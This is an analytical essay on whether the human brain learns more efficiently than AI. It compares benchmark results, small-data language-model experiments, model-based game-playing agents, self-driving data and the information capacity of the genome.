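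The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different developers. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people, because human players also remember their recent thoughts. With that harness, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on the number of actions used, since it reflects how much experience a player needs to work out a game.

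The human baseline is the median number of actions taken by members of the public who completed a level. Astra therefore beat a typical successful player, but that does not make it superhuman at these games. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI.

### Where AI still falls short

Open-ended research is harder to score than a game because part of the work is deciding what would count as a good answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) tested agents running Claude Opus 4.8 on the questions from unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. The study covered only two cases, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger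 models since.

A larger benchmark, ASI-Bench, suggests a similar weakness. It consists of 60 research tasks in 11 scientific fields, and its developers tested 18 combinations of models and software. In their results, as quoted in a press release from the Swedish company Unizen AI, the best combination scored 72.29 out of 100 when the instructions included the full method. When the instructions gave only the objective and the data, the best score was 51.60, and the average fell from about 51 to 27. Models evidently do much worse when they have to choose the method themselves, which scientists do routinely. These scores compare models with one another, so they don't measure how far any of them is from a scientist. Unizen AI also reports a score of about 80 for its own program, which uses no language model and contains calculations built for each task. If that is right, a high score on this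 benchmark doesn't require general research ability.

AI systems also still need supervision on long tasks. According to OpenAI's figures from September 2026, a person had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. OpenAI released its newest flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports that it answered 62.5% of the questions in a test of spreadsheet and document analysis correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard and the attempts were independent, it would get 91% right on a single attempt. An analyst with that accuracy might seem competent, but a manager who has to rely on each answer would care more about the 62.5%.

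Physical skills are uneven too. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, but the parts on a production line are similar and appear in similar places all day. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that AI still can't make robots do complex, open-ended work, whereas a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm or humanoid remotely within hours. If a robot can do a job when a person controls it but not when AI does, its motors and cameras are good enough and the AI is the weak part. Patel cites no trial that directly compares human and AI control of the same robot.

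People also keep learning at work, while a model's parameters normally stay the same after release until someone trains it again. A model can adapt during a conversation and keep notes between conversations, but an employee who has spent six months in an office knows which colleague to ask and which figures to distrust without consulting notes. Most benchmarks don't measure this difference because every attempt starts from the same model. Even Astra's notes in ARC-AGI-3 carry forward only within a single game.

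Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* predicts that this unevenness will remain when AI first matches people at AI research overall, with AI much stronger in some ways, such as speed and the number of copies that can work in parallel, and much weaker in others, including how well it generalises. On that view, AI will not reach human level on a single date.

### One model against all of humanity's specialists

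Whether a model is below human level depends on whether it is compared with one person or with the best expert in each field. A cardiologist knows more about hearts than a model does, a lawyer drafts better contracts and a novelist writes better prose, but no person can do all three at an expert's level. The choice of comparison also mattered in 2025, when Epoch AI gave 23 FrontierMath problems to eight teams of strong mathematics students and experts. The average team solved 19% of the problems, and the teams combined solved 35%, counting every problem that at least one team solved. OpenAI's o4-mini solved about 22%, more than the average team but less than the teams combined.

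The choice of which humans to compare AI with also changes the resources on the human side of the argument from compute and data. Training Grok 4 took about as much compute as 500 human lifetimes. The best people in 1,000 fields represent about 1,000 lifetimes of learning, or twice that compute. If we compare Grok 4 with all of them, the first version's claim that AI has had more compute is false.

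The claim about data still holds after this correction. If 500 specialists each hear and read 200 million tokens, they take in 100 billion in total, and a model trained on 20 trillion tokens still uses 200 times as much. The real ratio is higher, because the specialists share most of their vocabulary and schooling.

A comparison can also be unfair in AI's favor. Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO simulates several specialists discussing each case, but Microsoft compared it with individual generalist doctors. A group of doctors with different specialties would be a closer match.

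### How much computation an answer takes

People comparing abilities also tend to ignore how much computation each side uses to reach an answer. A participant in ARC Prize's tests attempted about nine games in 90 minutes, or one every ten minutes. At 1e15 FLOP/s, a brain performs 6e17 FLOP in ten minutes. If a model of Claude Mythos's size uses 2.5e12 FLOP per token, as guessed earlier, it would match this by processing 240,000 tokens. If it beat the person after processing a billion tokens, it would have used as much computation as a brain does in 29 days.

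Prices are a poor substitute for this calculation because they don't measure FLOP, and the price of a human attempt depends heavily on what is counted. ARC Prize paid its participants about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses, mostly for their time. At that rate, the $18,817 cost of Astra's best run would have paid for nearly 1,500 human attempts. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a brain uses on a game would cost 0.067 cents if bought as electricity, about 19,000 times less than the fee.

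Models also get cheaper quickly. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) gives the November results of the Intelligence Index, a collection of tests that Artificial Analysis uses to rank models. OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.2 model, Sol, is level with September's GPT-6 Astra and costs $1.01 per task, compared with $6.24. The top scores are 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 62 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 60 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

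GPT-6.2 Astra costs $4.00 per task. At OpenAI's prices, that would buy 100,000 tokens of output or 500,000 tokens of new input. If the model is about the size guessed for Claude Mythos, processing those tokens would take between 2.5e17 and 1.25e18 FLOP, or what a brain does in 4 to 21 minutes. The model's size could be quite different, but the calculation suggests the best models don't need far more computation than a person to answer questions of this kind.

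### Running the argument one ability at a time

AI is ahead of people at some things and behind at others, so "AI is not superhuman" is too coarse a premise. If superhuman means better at everything, the premise is true, but it would still be true if AI were behind in only one ability, which would be weak evidence about the brain's algorithms in general. The argument has to be made separately for each ability, using the compute and data that went into that ability.

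The premise that current AI is below human level fails for hard mathematics problems with checkable answers. The argument concerns the resources of one brain, so AI should be compared with one mathematician. It is very unlikely that any individual could solve 97.6% of the problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, which come from many specialties. The first version of the argument therefore gives no reason to think that the brain has a better algorithm for this kind of work. The score doesn't show that AI's algorithm is as good as the brain's either, because a worse algorithm could reach the same score with hundreds of lifetimes of compute and 100,000 times as much text.

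For controlling a robot in unfamiliar surroundings, the premise holds for data if Patel is right that developers have collected millions of hours of demonstrations, at least ten times the 90,000 hours that a 16-year-old has been awake. It may not hold for compute, because the models that control robots have often been much smaller than frontier language models, and some have probably been trained with less than a human lifetime's worth of compute. So the argument here supports the claim that the brain uses data more efficiently, but not that it uses compute more efficiently. Even the claim about data depends on whether an hour of watching someone else steer a robot teaches as much as an hour of moving one's own body.

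## Checking whether sample efficiency explains the gap

If people are more sample-efficient than AI, the brain has better algorithms in the sense that it learns more from the same amount of data. Sample efficiency is a rival explanation only to the claim that the brain also gets more ability from each FLOP, because a learner can make up for having less data by using more computation.

A learner can get more from the same text by doing more computation on it, as a student does by rereading hard chapters and doing every exercise. By the earlier estimates, the brain performs about 5e15 FLOP for each token a person hears or reads, 200 times as many as a large training run uses per token. Internet text was plentiful, so, according to the LessWrong post, it was usually cheaper for developers to give a model new text than to make it learn more from text it had already seen. Some of the gap in data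 may therefore be due to price. Researchers can test this by limiting models to about as much data as a person gets.

### Language models with a child's supply of words

Since 2023, researchers have run BabyLM, a yearly competition to train language models on small amounts of text. One track allows 10 million words and another allows 100 million, roughly what a child has heard by age 13. Since 2025, entrants have been limited to ten passes through the text. The 2026 round kept these limits, added a track that combines English, Dutch and Chinese, and let entrants in the main tracks use pictures or feedback from a larger model.

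One of the competition's main tests is BLiMP, which has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares leading models with people. The best model was GPT-BERT, which learns to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. It scored 81% when trained on 10 million words and 86% when trained on 100 million. Individual people score about 90%, and the combined judgement of 20 people scores 96%.

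GPT-BERT had some help getting that close. Only a third of its training text came from the competition's own collection. Another third came from Cosmopedia, a set of textbooks and stories written by a large language model, so GPT-BERT benefited indirectly from that model's much larger training set. Its developers also made more passes through the text than the rules now allow. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser, 2026) gives scores of 72% and 79% for versions that kept to ten passes and read only from left to right. Bazin and colleagues object even to ten passes, because a child hears a sentence once. The organisers justified repeated passes by arguing that people can return to their memories of what they heard.

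More text doesn't necessarily raise a model's BLiMP score much. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which Meta had trained on trillions of tokens. So a language model doesn't need anything like 100,000 times as many words as a person to make ordinary judgements of grammar.

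Other abilities need more data. To turn "the dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. Models trained on 10 million words do little better than chance on questions of this kind, and those trained on 50 million fail in much the same way. By about age five, children process sentences much as adults do. They have heard around 50 million words by then, according to the estimate Bazin and colleagues use.

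The small models also do very poorly on world knowledge. In a test called EWoK, the task is to pick which of two situations makes a sentence more plausible. Gülbahar and colleagues got 55% from their best model trained on 100 million words. Guessing gives 50%, and people get about 95%.

The entrants also lack in-context learning, the ability that makes large models look like quick learners. A frontier model can often pick up a new notation from a single example in its prompt. Charpentier and colleagues wanted to test the entrants this way but concluded that models trained on so little data could not do it reliably. They cite evidence that the necessary circuits form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, which is 12 to 25 times what a person hears and reads while growing up.

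### Copying a child's circumstances

The competition also tests whether children learn faster because of the order and kind of language they hear. Many entrants have trained models on easy text before hard text, but this hasn't consistently improved results. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* (2025) describes one exception, in which a model was trained to fill in missing nouns and verbs first and other kinds of word later. Training on speech addressed to children hasn't made a clear difference either. In one experiment that Bazin and colleagues review, models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children got the same BLiMP score as models trained on as many words of Wikipedia.

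Adding pictures to the training text has not helped so far. In 2024, no team beat the organisers' models for combined pictures and text, and the only such entry in 2025 did worse than those models. Feedback from a larger model helped little. The best interactive entry of 2025 averaged 54.4 on the language tests, slightly above the organisers' interactive model (54.1) but below an ordinary GPT-2 trained without such feedback (55.4).

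These are failures of particular attempts, and small networks may be unable to use pictures or advice that a child could use. Still, the failures make it harder to believe that an ordinary language model would learn like a child from a child's lessons. Doing well with little data also doesn't make a model more like a child. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists measures of human likeness used in the current tests, including whether a model has difficulty with the same words that slow down human readers, and whether it learns words in the same order as children. In the 10-million-word track of 2025, the model that won on ability scored 8.4 for human likeness, while the model that won on human likeness scored 31.5.

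All the models in these experiments were trained with far less computation than a child's brain performs. The organisers' 100-million-word version of GPT-BERT has 120 million parameters and processed 1.6 billion tokens, counting repeats. At six FLOP per parameter per token, its training took about 1.2e18 FLOP, which a brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s would perform in about 20 minutes. At that rate, a 13-year-old's brain has performed about 350,000 times as much. The competition therefore shows what models trained with little compute learn from as many words as a child hears, but a model trained with much more compute might learn more from them.

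### Seeing through one child's camera

In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Wai Keen Vong and colleagues matched a child's experience more closely. They used 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore on his head at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video provided about 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances, mostly spoken by his parents. They trained a network to give similar internal codes to a frame and an utterance that occurred together, and different codes to a frame and an utterance that did not.

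The network had to choose which of four pictures matched a word. Across 22 words, it was right 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million pictures with captions, got 67% on the same test. The test pictures came from the child's own videos, which gave the small network an advantage. With clean photographs of different objects of the same kinds, the small network was right only about 35% of the time.

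A child is awake for roughly 7,000 hours between 6 and 25 months of age, so the network learned from about 1% of what this child saw and heard. But it learned to match some nouns to pictures, while many two-year-olds know hundreds of words and have begun to combine them. The experiment shows that a general learning method can begin to learn word meanings from very little experience, but not how much more it would need to reach a two-year-old's command of language.

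Gwern lists this study among several in which artificial networks seem to learn about as well as people or animals from small amounts of data. In another, researchers raised newborn chicks in chambers where they saw a single virtual object, then trained transformers on simulated views from inside the same chambers. Both the chicks and the networks learned to recognise the object from new angles. These results are evidence against the idea that artificial networks are bad at learning from each example. But they only cover narrow skills, and the largest gaps are in broad skills.

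### Learning games from little play

The most impressive gains in sample efficiency come from model-based reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to predict how its surroundings will respond to its actions and then practises on those predictions. EfficientZero V2 (Wang et al., 2024) learns old Atari video games this way from 100,000 moves per game, or about two hours of play. Before each real move, it tries out possible moves in its learned model, and it also reviews earlier play to work out what it should have done.

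Researchers put the scores of different games on one scale with this formula:

normalised score = (program − random play) / (person − random play)

Scores are scaled so that random play is 0 and the human player is 1. The human player was a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours, which is similar to the amount of play the AI had. According to the LessWrong post, EfficientZero V2 has a mean score of 2.43 and a median of 1.29 over 26 games.

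The mean is high because of a few very large wins. In Asterix the program scored about 62,000 against the person's 8,500, a normalised score of about 7. It beat the person in 15 games, mostly ones that reward quick reactions every few seconds, and lost in 11, sometimes very badly. In Private Eye, where rewards are rare and a player has to search for clues, it scored 100 and the person nearly 70,000.

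A program can therefore learn many simple games from as little play as a person. The comparison is in one respect unfair to the program, because it starts with no prior knowledge, while the human tester already knew what a ladder or a monster was. But EfficientZero V2 learns each game separately and only has to model a small world, so we can't infer from its success in Asterix how much data the same method would need for cooking or conversation.

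Dreamer 4, from Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), applies the idea to Minecraft, a game with a large open world. It learned a model of the game from 2,500 hours of recorded human play, then practised by trial and reward inside that model, without playing the real game during training. It was the first program to find diamonds after learning only from recordings, and the LessWrong post reports that it did much better than earlier programs that used 100 times as much data. It also learned most of what it needed about the effects of actions when only 100 of the 2,500 hours included the players' key presses.

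Even with a hundredfold saving, Dreamer 4 is still far from matching a person. It found a diamond in only 0.7% of its hour-long test games, while skilled players usually find one in less than an hour. A person awake 16 hours a day would need more than five months to watch the recordings it learned from.

According to the LessWrong post, language models have no real equivalent of this method. Their later training consists of attempts at real tasks, with no separate model of the world to practise in. Nobody has yet built such a model for the range of subjects language models cover. One commenter adds that people plan in large steps, such as "drive to the shop", while most of these programs predict one small action at a time.

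### Buying data efficiency with computation

The simplest way to spend more computation on the same text is to train on it again. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, the 2023 study of repetition, found that the benefit fades with each pass. In its fitted formula, n passes through a text are worth as much as this many times the amount of new text:

1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−(n−1)/15.4))

Four passes through a text are equivalent to one pass through 3.7 times as much new text. Ten passes are equivalent to 7.8 times as much, and the limit is 16.4 times, however many passes are made. The brain-sized network considered earlier would have enough compute for about eight passes through a person's 200 million tokens, equivalent to 1.3 billion new tokens. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, that would lower its predicted loss from 3.74 to about 2.8, still far above GPT-3's 2.0. This estimate is optimistic,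 because the formula assumes that a network can keep learning from repeated text instead of memorising it.

The usual obstacle is overfitting, in which a network memorises quirks of its training text as well as learning patterns that hold elsewhere. Gülbahar and colleagues trained transformers with 13 million to 1.2 billion parameters on 10 to 100 million words. Larger networks always fitted the training text better, but past a certain size they did worse on some of the tests, especially with the least text. On average over three tests, the best size was about 29 million parameters for 10 million words and 1.2 billion for 100 million words. With both amounts of text, making more than ten passes over it worsened the results.

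They then tried to add computation without adding parameters. Their recursive networks send each token through the same layer many times, much as a person might reread a sentence before moving on. With 10 million words of training text, 16 rounds through the layer raised the BLiMP score from 70.1% to 71.0%, and more rounds didn't help. With 100 million words, a larger recursive network scored 80.7%, compared with 79.7% for the best ordinary network, but by rough arithmetic the recursive network used about five times as much compute. Ten times as much text raised the ordinary score by 9.6 points, so a one-point gain is what you'd expect from perhaps 25% more text.

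*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) got more from a different approach. The researchers tested how good a model could get with unlimited computation but only 200 million tokens of web text, which is also Patel's figure for a person. They relied mainly on weight decay, which steadily pulls every parameter towards zero so the network keeps only what the text repeatedly supports. The best setting was 30 times stronger than usual. They also trained several networks separately and averaged their predictions, which cancels some of the errors the networks don't share.

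They estimated, by extrapolating to networks of unlimited size and number, that the combination needs about a fifth as much data as a well-tuned ordinary method. For a model already trained on other text and then trained on mathematical text, the saving was 17.5-fold. Training one small network to imitate the group kept most of the benefit.

Another approach is to have a model write new text based on existing text. Yang and colleagues (2025) found pairs of related documents in a training set, trained a model to write one from the other, and used it to produce new documents on the same subjects. According to the LessWrong post, this gave up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that 20 times as much real text would have given. If scores rise with the logarithm of the amount of text, that gain is equivalent to having up to about six times as much real text. They used up to a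 trillion tokens, and the method may help less with only 200 million. At the scale of BabyLM, remixing sentences was one of the winning approaches in 2023, but a similar effort in 2024 was less successful, according to The Transmitter.

A few methods save both data and computation. Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 160 million tokens of artificial patterns, each produced by a simple hidden rule, before showing it any language. It then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. Preparing the network with ten times as many tokens of web text instead helped less. So current methods have not reached the point where using less data always requires more computation.

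### How much of the gap these savings cover

| Method | Data saved |
|---|---|
| Repeated passes, without limit | up to 16-fold |
| Strong weight decay and groups of networks | about 5-fold, or 17.5-fold for mathematical text |
| Writing new text from old | about 6-fold, by a rough conversion |
| Preparation on artificial patterns | 1.4- to 1.6-fold |
| Recursive networks | about 1.25-fold |
| Practice in a learned model of Minecraft | about 100-fold |

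Multiplying the five savings for language, using the fivefold figure for weight decay, gives about 800. The true total is probably much lower, partly because Kim's team started from a method that already repeated its text, and because nobody has shown that the other savings can all be combined. A frontier model trains on about 100,000 times as many tokens as a person, so even a factor of 800 would leave more than a hundredfold difference. Making the network infinitely large would save another factor of 7 or 8 at best, and Kim's estimate already includes the effect of size.

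However, the figure of 100,000 compares learners with different abilities, so it is not a proper measure of sample efficiency. Frontier models know far more law, medicine and programming than any one person, and some of their training text went into learning those subjects. A fairer calculation would compare how much data each learner needs to reach the same skill. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, 1,500 times a person's total, and did better than the average human rater on the MMLU exam questions. If the savings really did multiply to several hundred, they would explain most of this 1,500-fold gap.

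One would expect a text model to do best on exam questions, though. For skills that AI still lacks, such as open-ended work with a robot, we don't know what amount of data to put into the calculation, because no amount has been enough so far.

The experiments also show that more compute doesn't automatically make up for less data. A developer with 200 million tokens and 1e24 FLOP couldn't just make an ordinary network larger or train it for longer, because it would overfit. The developer would need a method that keeps improving while using 5e15 FLOP on each token, and nobody has demonstrated one. If the brain learns mainly from words, it has such a method, and its algorithm is better than any current one at human amounts of compute and data. This holds even if the brain gets no more from each FLOP than AI does when text is plentiful. If the sensory stream matters more than words, the brain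 has many more tokens to spread its computation over, and the argument is weaker.

### Whether imagined experience counts as data

The LessWrong post argues from results like EfficientZero V2's that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. According to the post, some algorithmic pieces are still missing, mainly learned world models, but known techniques will probably supply most of them, though this would take more computation.

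Byrnes objects to counting only the real games a program plays and leaving out those it simulates. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, played 40 million games against itself. If someone showed that it could have learned the rules from 100 real games and simulated the other 39,999,900, Byrnes would find that interesting, but he would still regard 40 million as an important fact about how AlphaZero learns. When he compares machines with people, he also treats repeated passes through the same text as largely irrelevant, for the same reason that he would count AlphaStar's self-play.

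Whether imagined games should count as data depends on whether the comparison counts computation separately. If it does, adding them to the data would count them twice, and two hours of Atari is a fair figure for how much EfficientZero V2 had to observe. But those two hours don't show that the program learns as efficiently as a person overall, since it may need far more imagined practice. Byrnes's objection is a good argument against that conclusion.

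A commenter suggested that people may do the same thing, running most of their mental simulations unconsciously and much faster than real time. If so, a person would have an enormous amount of imagined experience too. Byrnes finds this implausible, though he didn't explain why in that discussion. Either way, the estimate of lifetime compute already covers everything the brain does, conscious or not.

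### Learning one more skill

A second dispute is about models that have finished their main training. If people learn quickly only because they already know a lot, a model that has read trillions of tokens should also learn its next skill quickly. Patel argues that it doesn't. Developers pay hundreds of specialists to produce examples, marking schemes and written-out reasoning for each new skill, even one as routine as turning old documents into tidy Word files. A programmer who already knows a few languages can learn another with far less instruction.

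On the other side, the LessWrong post gives examples of models learning from very little data. They can use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading its documentation once, or follow the conventions of a new codebase within a session. Gwern mentions the harder test of translating Kalamang, a language spoken by fewer than 200 people in Indonesia, from a single grammar book. In 2024 Google reported that its Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the grammar book, a word list and a few hundred example sentences, translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material.

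Both descriptions are accurate, but they concern different kinds of learning. The Kalamang result depends on having the book in the prompt. The model retains nothing after the session ends, so it must process the whole book again next time. The specialists' examples change the model's parameters, so the skill lasts and the model can use it reliably in many situations. A person who studies a grammar book learns in both ways at once, since they can use what they read right away and still remember part of it a week later.

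Developers also have a commercial reason to use far more examples than a model needs. They sell one skill to millions of customers and can afford to make it very reliable, so their spending on specialists doesn't show how few examples would be enough. Patel gives no experiment in which a person and a trained model learn the same lasting skill from the same examples. His argument is still the harder one for sceptics of the gap to answer, because the gap he describes can't be explained by the model having started from nothing.

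### The teenage driver

Learning to drive is the usual example of human sample efficiency, but the size of the gap depends almost entirely on which hours one counts. The table compares both Patel's 20 hours of practice and the teenager's whole waking life with the earlier estimates for Tesla's customers and Waymo's cars. The last row adds 67 million hours for Waymo's simulated driving, assuming two billion miles at 30 miles an hour.

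| What counts as experience | Teenager, hours | AI, hours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving only, Tesla | 20 | 330 million | 17 million |
| Driving only, Waymo | 20 | 7 million | 350,000 |
| The teenager's whole life, Tesla's road miles | 90,000 | 330 million | 3,600 |
| The teenager's whole life, Waymo's road miles | 90,000 | 7 million | 70 |
| The teenager's whole life, Waymo's road and simulated miles | 90,000 | 74 million | 800 |

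The first two rows leave out everything the teenager learned before starting to drive. The next two are better because they count the years a 16-year-old has spent learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. The choice between the last row and the one above it depends on the earlier dispute about imagined experience. All the AI figures are fleet totals or rough guesses.

Teenagers learning to drive and self-driving car companies also aim for different standards. Twenty hours of practice can be enough to pass a driving test, but American drivers aged 16 to 19 have nearly three times as many fatal crashes per mile as older drivers. A company that wants to run cars without a driver needs to do much better than that, and many of its miles go towards finding and correcting rare mistakes. The companies might have reached a teenager's level of skill with far less data, but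 nobody has published how much less.

Network size is another possible explanation. Tesla's current onboard computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, which can hold at most 32 billion parameters at half a byte each. A brain with 100 trillion synapses has about 3,000 times as many, counting one parameter per synapse. The LessWrong post argues that a network this small has to compensate with more data, and that it may never become fully reliable however many miles it learns from. This could explain a large ratio, because a small network close to its limit needs huge amounts of data for each further improvement.

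Byrnes proposes a thought experiment that avoids all these complications. Suppose any general learning algorithm that exists today got the equivalent of 18 years of experience in virtual worlds, with videos to watch and books to read, and then 30 hours in a real car. He is confident that no known algorithm would then drive like a person. He argues that if one could, somebody would have used it, since that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

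In reply, the post's author agreed that a few algorithmic ideas are still missing, especially for learning a world model that carries over to new situations, but disputed that the method would be easier. The author guessed there was a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged version of EfficientZero V2, with over 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's onboard computer, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Two years of continuous driving is 17,500 hours, which is less than a teenager's waking life but nearly 900 times as much driving as the teenager needs.

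A network too large to run in a car could still be tested in a simulator, so the size of the onboard computer doesn't explain why nobody has demonstrated such a learner. The compute needed for training doesn't clearly explain it either. By the earlier calculation, training a brain-sized network on one picture a second up to age 12 would take 6e25 FLOP, about an eighth of what xAI used for Grok 4. Driving needs more pictures per second than that, and assembling 18 years of suitable experience would be a large project, so the absence of a demonstration is not proof. But it supports Byrnes on the most important point here. Even if both are allowed a lifetime of earlier experience, no existing system has learned to drive from a few dozen hours of practice, as millions of teenagers have.

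## Checking whether evolution explains the gap

A teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours has a brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, while a network starts training from random numbers. Many people therefore think that evolution did most of the learning in advance, and that it is unfair to compare one human lifetime with training from scratch. If so, people might need little data even without a better learning algorithm.

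The neuroscientist Anthony Zador makes this case from animal behaviour in *A critique of pure learning* (2019). He points out that a colt can walk within hours of birth, a squirrel can jump between trees within months, and a spider hatches ready to hunt. None of them has time for long training. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and pups raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents, so they can't have learned it from the adults around them.

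Zador describes an inner loop, in which an animal learns from its own experience, nested within an outer loop, in which evolution adjusts what animals are born with according to how many offspring they leave. Training an artificial neural network has to accomplish what both loops do for animals, so he suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name for it as "supervised learning", the usual term for training on examples with known answers.

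The argument is convincing for spiders but less clearly so for people. As Zador says, people spend more time learning than perhaps any other animal. They also learn things like driving and algebra, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared them for directly.

### How much the genome can hold

Nearly everything evolution passes on has to fit in the genome, which is about 3.1 billion letters long. Each letter is one of four chemical bases, so two bits are enough to specify it:

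3.1e9 letters × 2 bits = 6.2e9 bits ≈ 0.78 gigabytes

*Lost in translation* compares the information in the genome to the capacity of an old compact disc. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel gives the size as 3 gigabytes, a common figure that is four times too high. It is the size of the genome in a text file, which uses eight bits for each letter, though two are enough. Most cells have two copies of the genome, one from each parent, but the copies differ at only about one letter in a thousand, so the second adds little information.

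Most of the genome also seems to do nothing useful. Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014) estimated in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* that natural selection protects 8.2% of it from change, or about 64 megabytes. *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* gives a range of 3 to 15% for studies of this kind, or 23 to 116 megabytes. The ENCODE project's much higher figure of 80% includes any stretch of DNA with certain kinds of biochemical activity, whether or not that activity benefits the organism. Only part of the useful DNA concerns the brain.

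A human brain has at least 1e14 synapses. Storing a single bit for each would take 16,000 times the capacity of the genome. Zador's calculation gives a larger figure because it includes the information needed to specify where each connection leads. Picking out one neuron among 1e11 takes log2(1e11), or about 37 bits, so specifying every connection would take 3.7e15 bits, about 600,000 times what the genome holds. Small animals don't have this problem. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, calculate that the worm *C. elegans* has a genome of about 2e8 bits, while a table of all possible connections among its 302 neurons needs only about 9e4 bits.

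A trained frontier model would not fit in the human genome either. If it has 5 trillion parameters, as Patel guesses, and each takes one byte, it is more than 6,000 times too large.

The limit is even tighter for whatever makes people better learners than chimpanzees. The two genomes have about 34 million single-letter differences, affecting about 1.1% of letters, and a compressed list of them would take about 40 megabytes. Most of these differences probably have no effect.

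So the genome can't contain anything like a trained brain. It could still contain a little knowledge, or instructions for growing a network regular enough to have a short description.

### What a short code can pass on

Zador calls this mismatch the "genomic bottleneck". A genome can't specify every connection in a large brain, so it has to encode rules for growing one. For example, the rule "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" can wire a grid of any size. Other rules might match cells by the molecules on their surfaces, or repeat one small circuit across the cortex. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) adds that evolution can duplicate a module and put the copy to a new use.

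*The Genomic Code* (2024) compares the genome to the compressed code inside a generative model, such as a program that produces pictures of faces. The code captures what faces have in common, and some randomness in unpacking it makes every picture different. In the same way, a genome specifies a kind of brain, and the details depend on development, which is partly random.

The genome can also specify how a brain learns, including how synapses change, what counts as a reward, and at what age each part of the brain is most open to experience. A short rule can have a complicated result. In Zador's example, the rule is a one-sentence instruction to find the network that plays the board game Go as well as possible, given the game's rules, and learning supplies everything else.

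Brains often combine inborn tendencies with learning. When young rats first explore outside the nest, certain cells in their brains begin to respond to particular places. The rats are born with the tendency to form this map of their surroundings, but they have to learn the places on it. Zador thinks a similar combination may help children recognize faces and learn language.

Rules like these can save a learner far more data than their length suggests. A commenter on the LessWrong post points out that Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every possible program and favours short ones, needs enormous amounts of data only if what it is learning is enormously complex. But it also needs infinite computation. Real learners can't search every program, so a hint about where to look helps them a lot. For example, convolutional networks, which engineers modelled partly on the visual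 cortex, apply the same detector at every position in a picture. Without that rule, a network would have to learn to recognise an edge separately in each place.

### Squeezing a network through a bottleneck

Shuvaev's team, which includes Zador, built an artificial genomic bottleneck by using a small "genomic" network to generate the connection strengths of a larger one. The small network receives binary labels for two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. The team trained the large network briefly on a task, trained the small one to reproduce the resulting strengths, used it to generate the large network again, and repeated the cycle. They then tested the generated large network before training it any further.

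| Task | Compression | Score at "birth" | Score after full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| BeamRider, a video game | about 3,500-fold | nearly the full score | – |
| HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal | 4.9-fold | close to the full score | – |

Guessing would score 10% on both the digits and the photographs. A short code can therefore transmit real skill, at least for a narrow task.

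On the photographs, the compressed networks started ahead of networks with random starting values but then improved at the same rate. The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks* suggests that a genomic bottleneck could let artificial networks learn from far less data. This experiment supports only a head start on the task that produced the code, while the gap between people and AI is largely in learning new skills.

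The results for new tasks were mixed. A code from handwritten digits slightly slowed learning to recognise clothes. A code from the photographs, 92 times smaller than the trained network, helped with house numbers as much as copying the whole network did. When the researchers transferred only the first layer, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 for a direct copy. The simulated cheetah also adapted faster to stronger gravity if its starting network came from the code. Training without compression had often produced tricks, such as sliding on its back, that worked poorly in the new conditions.

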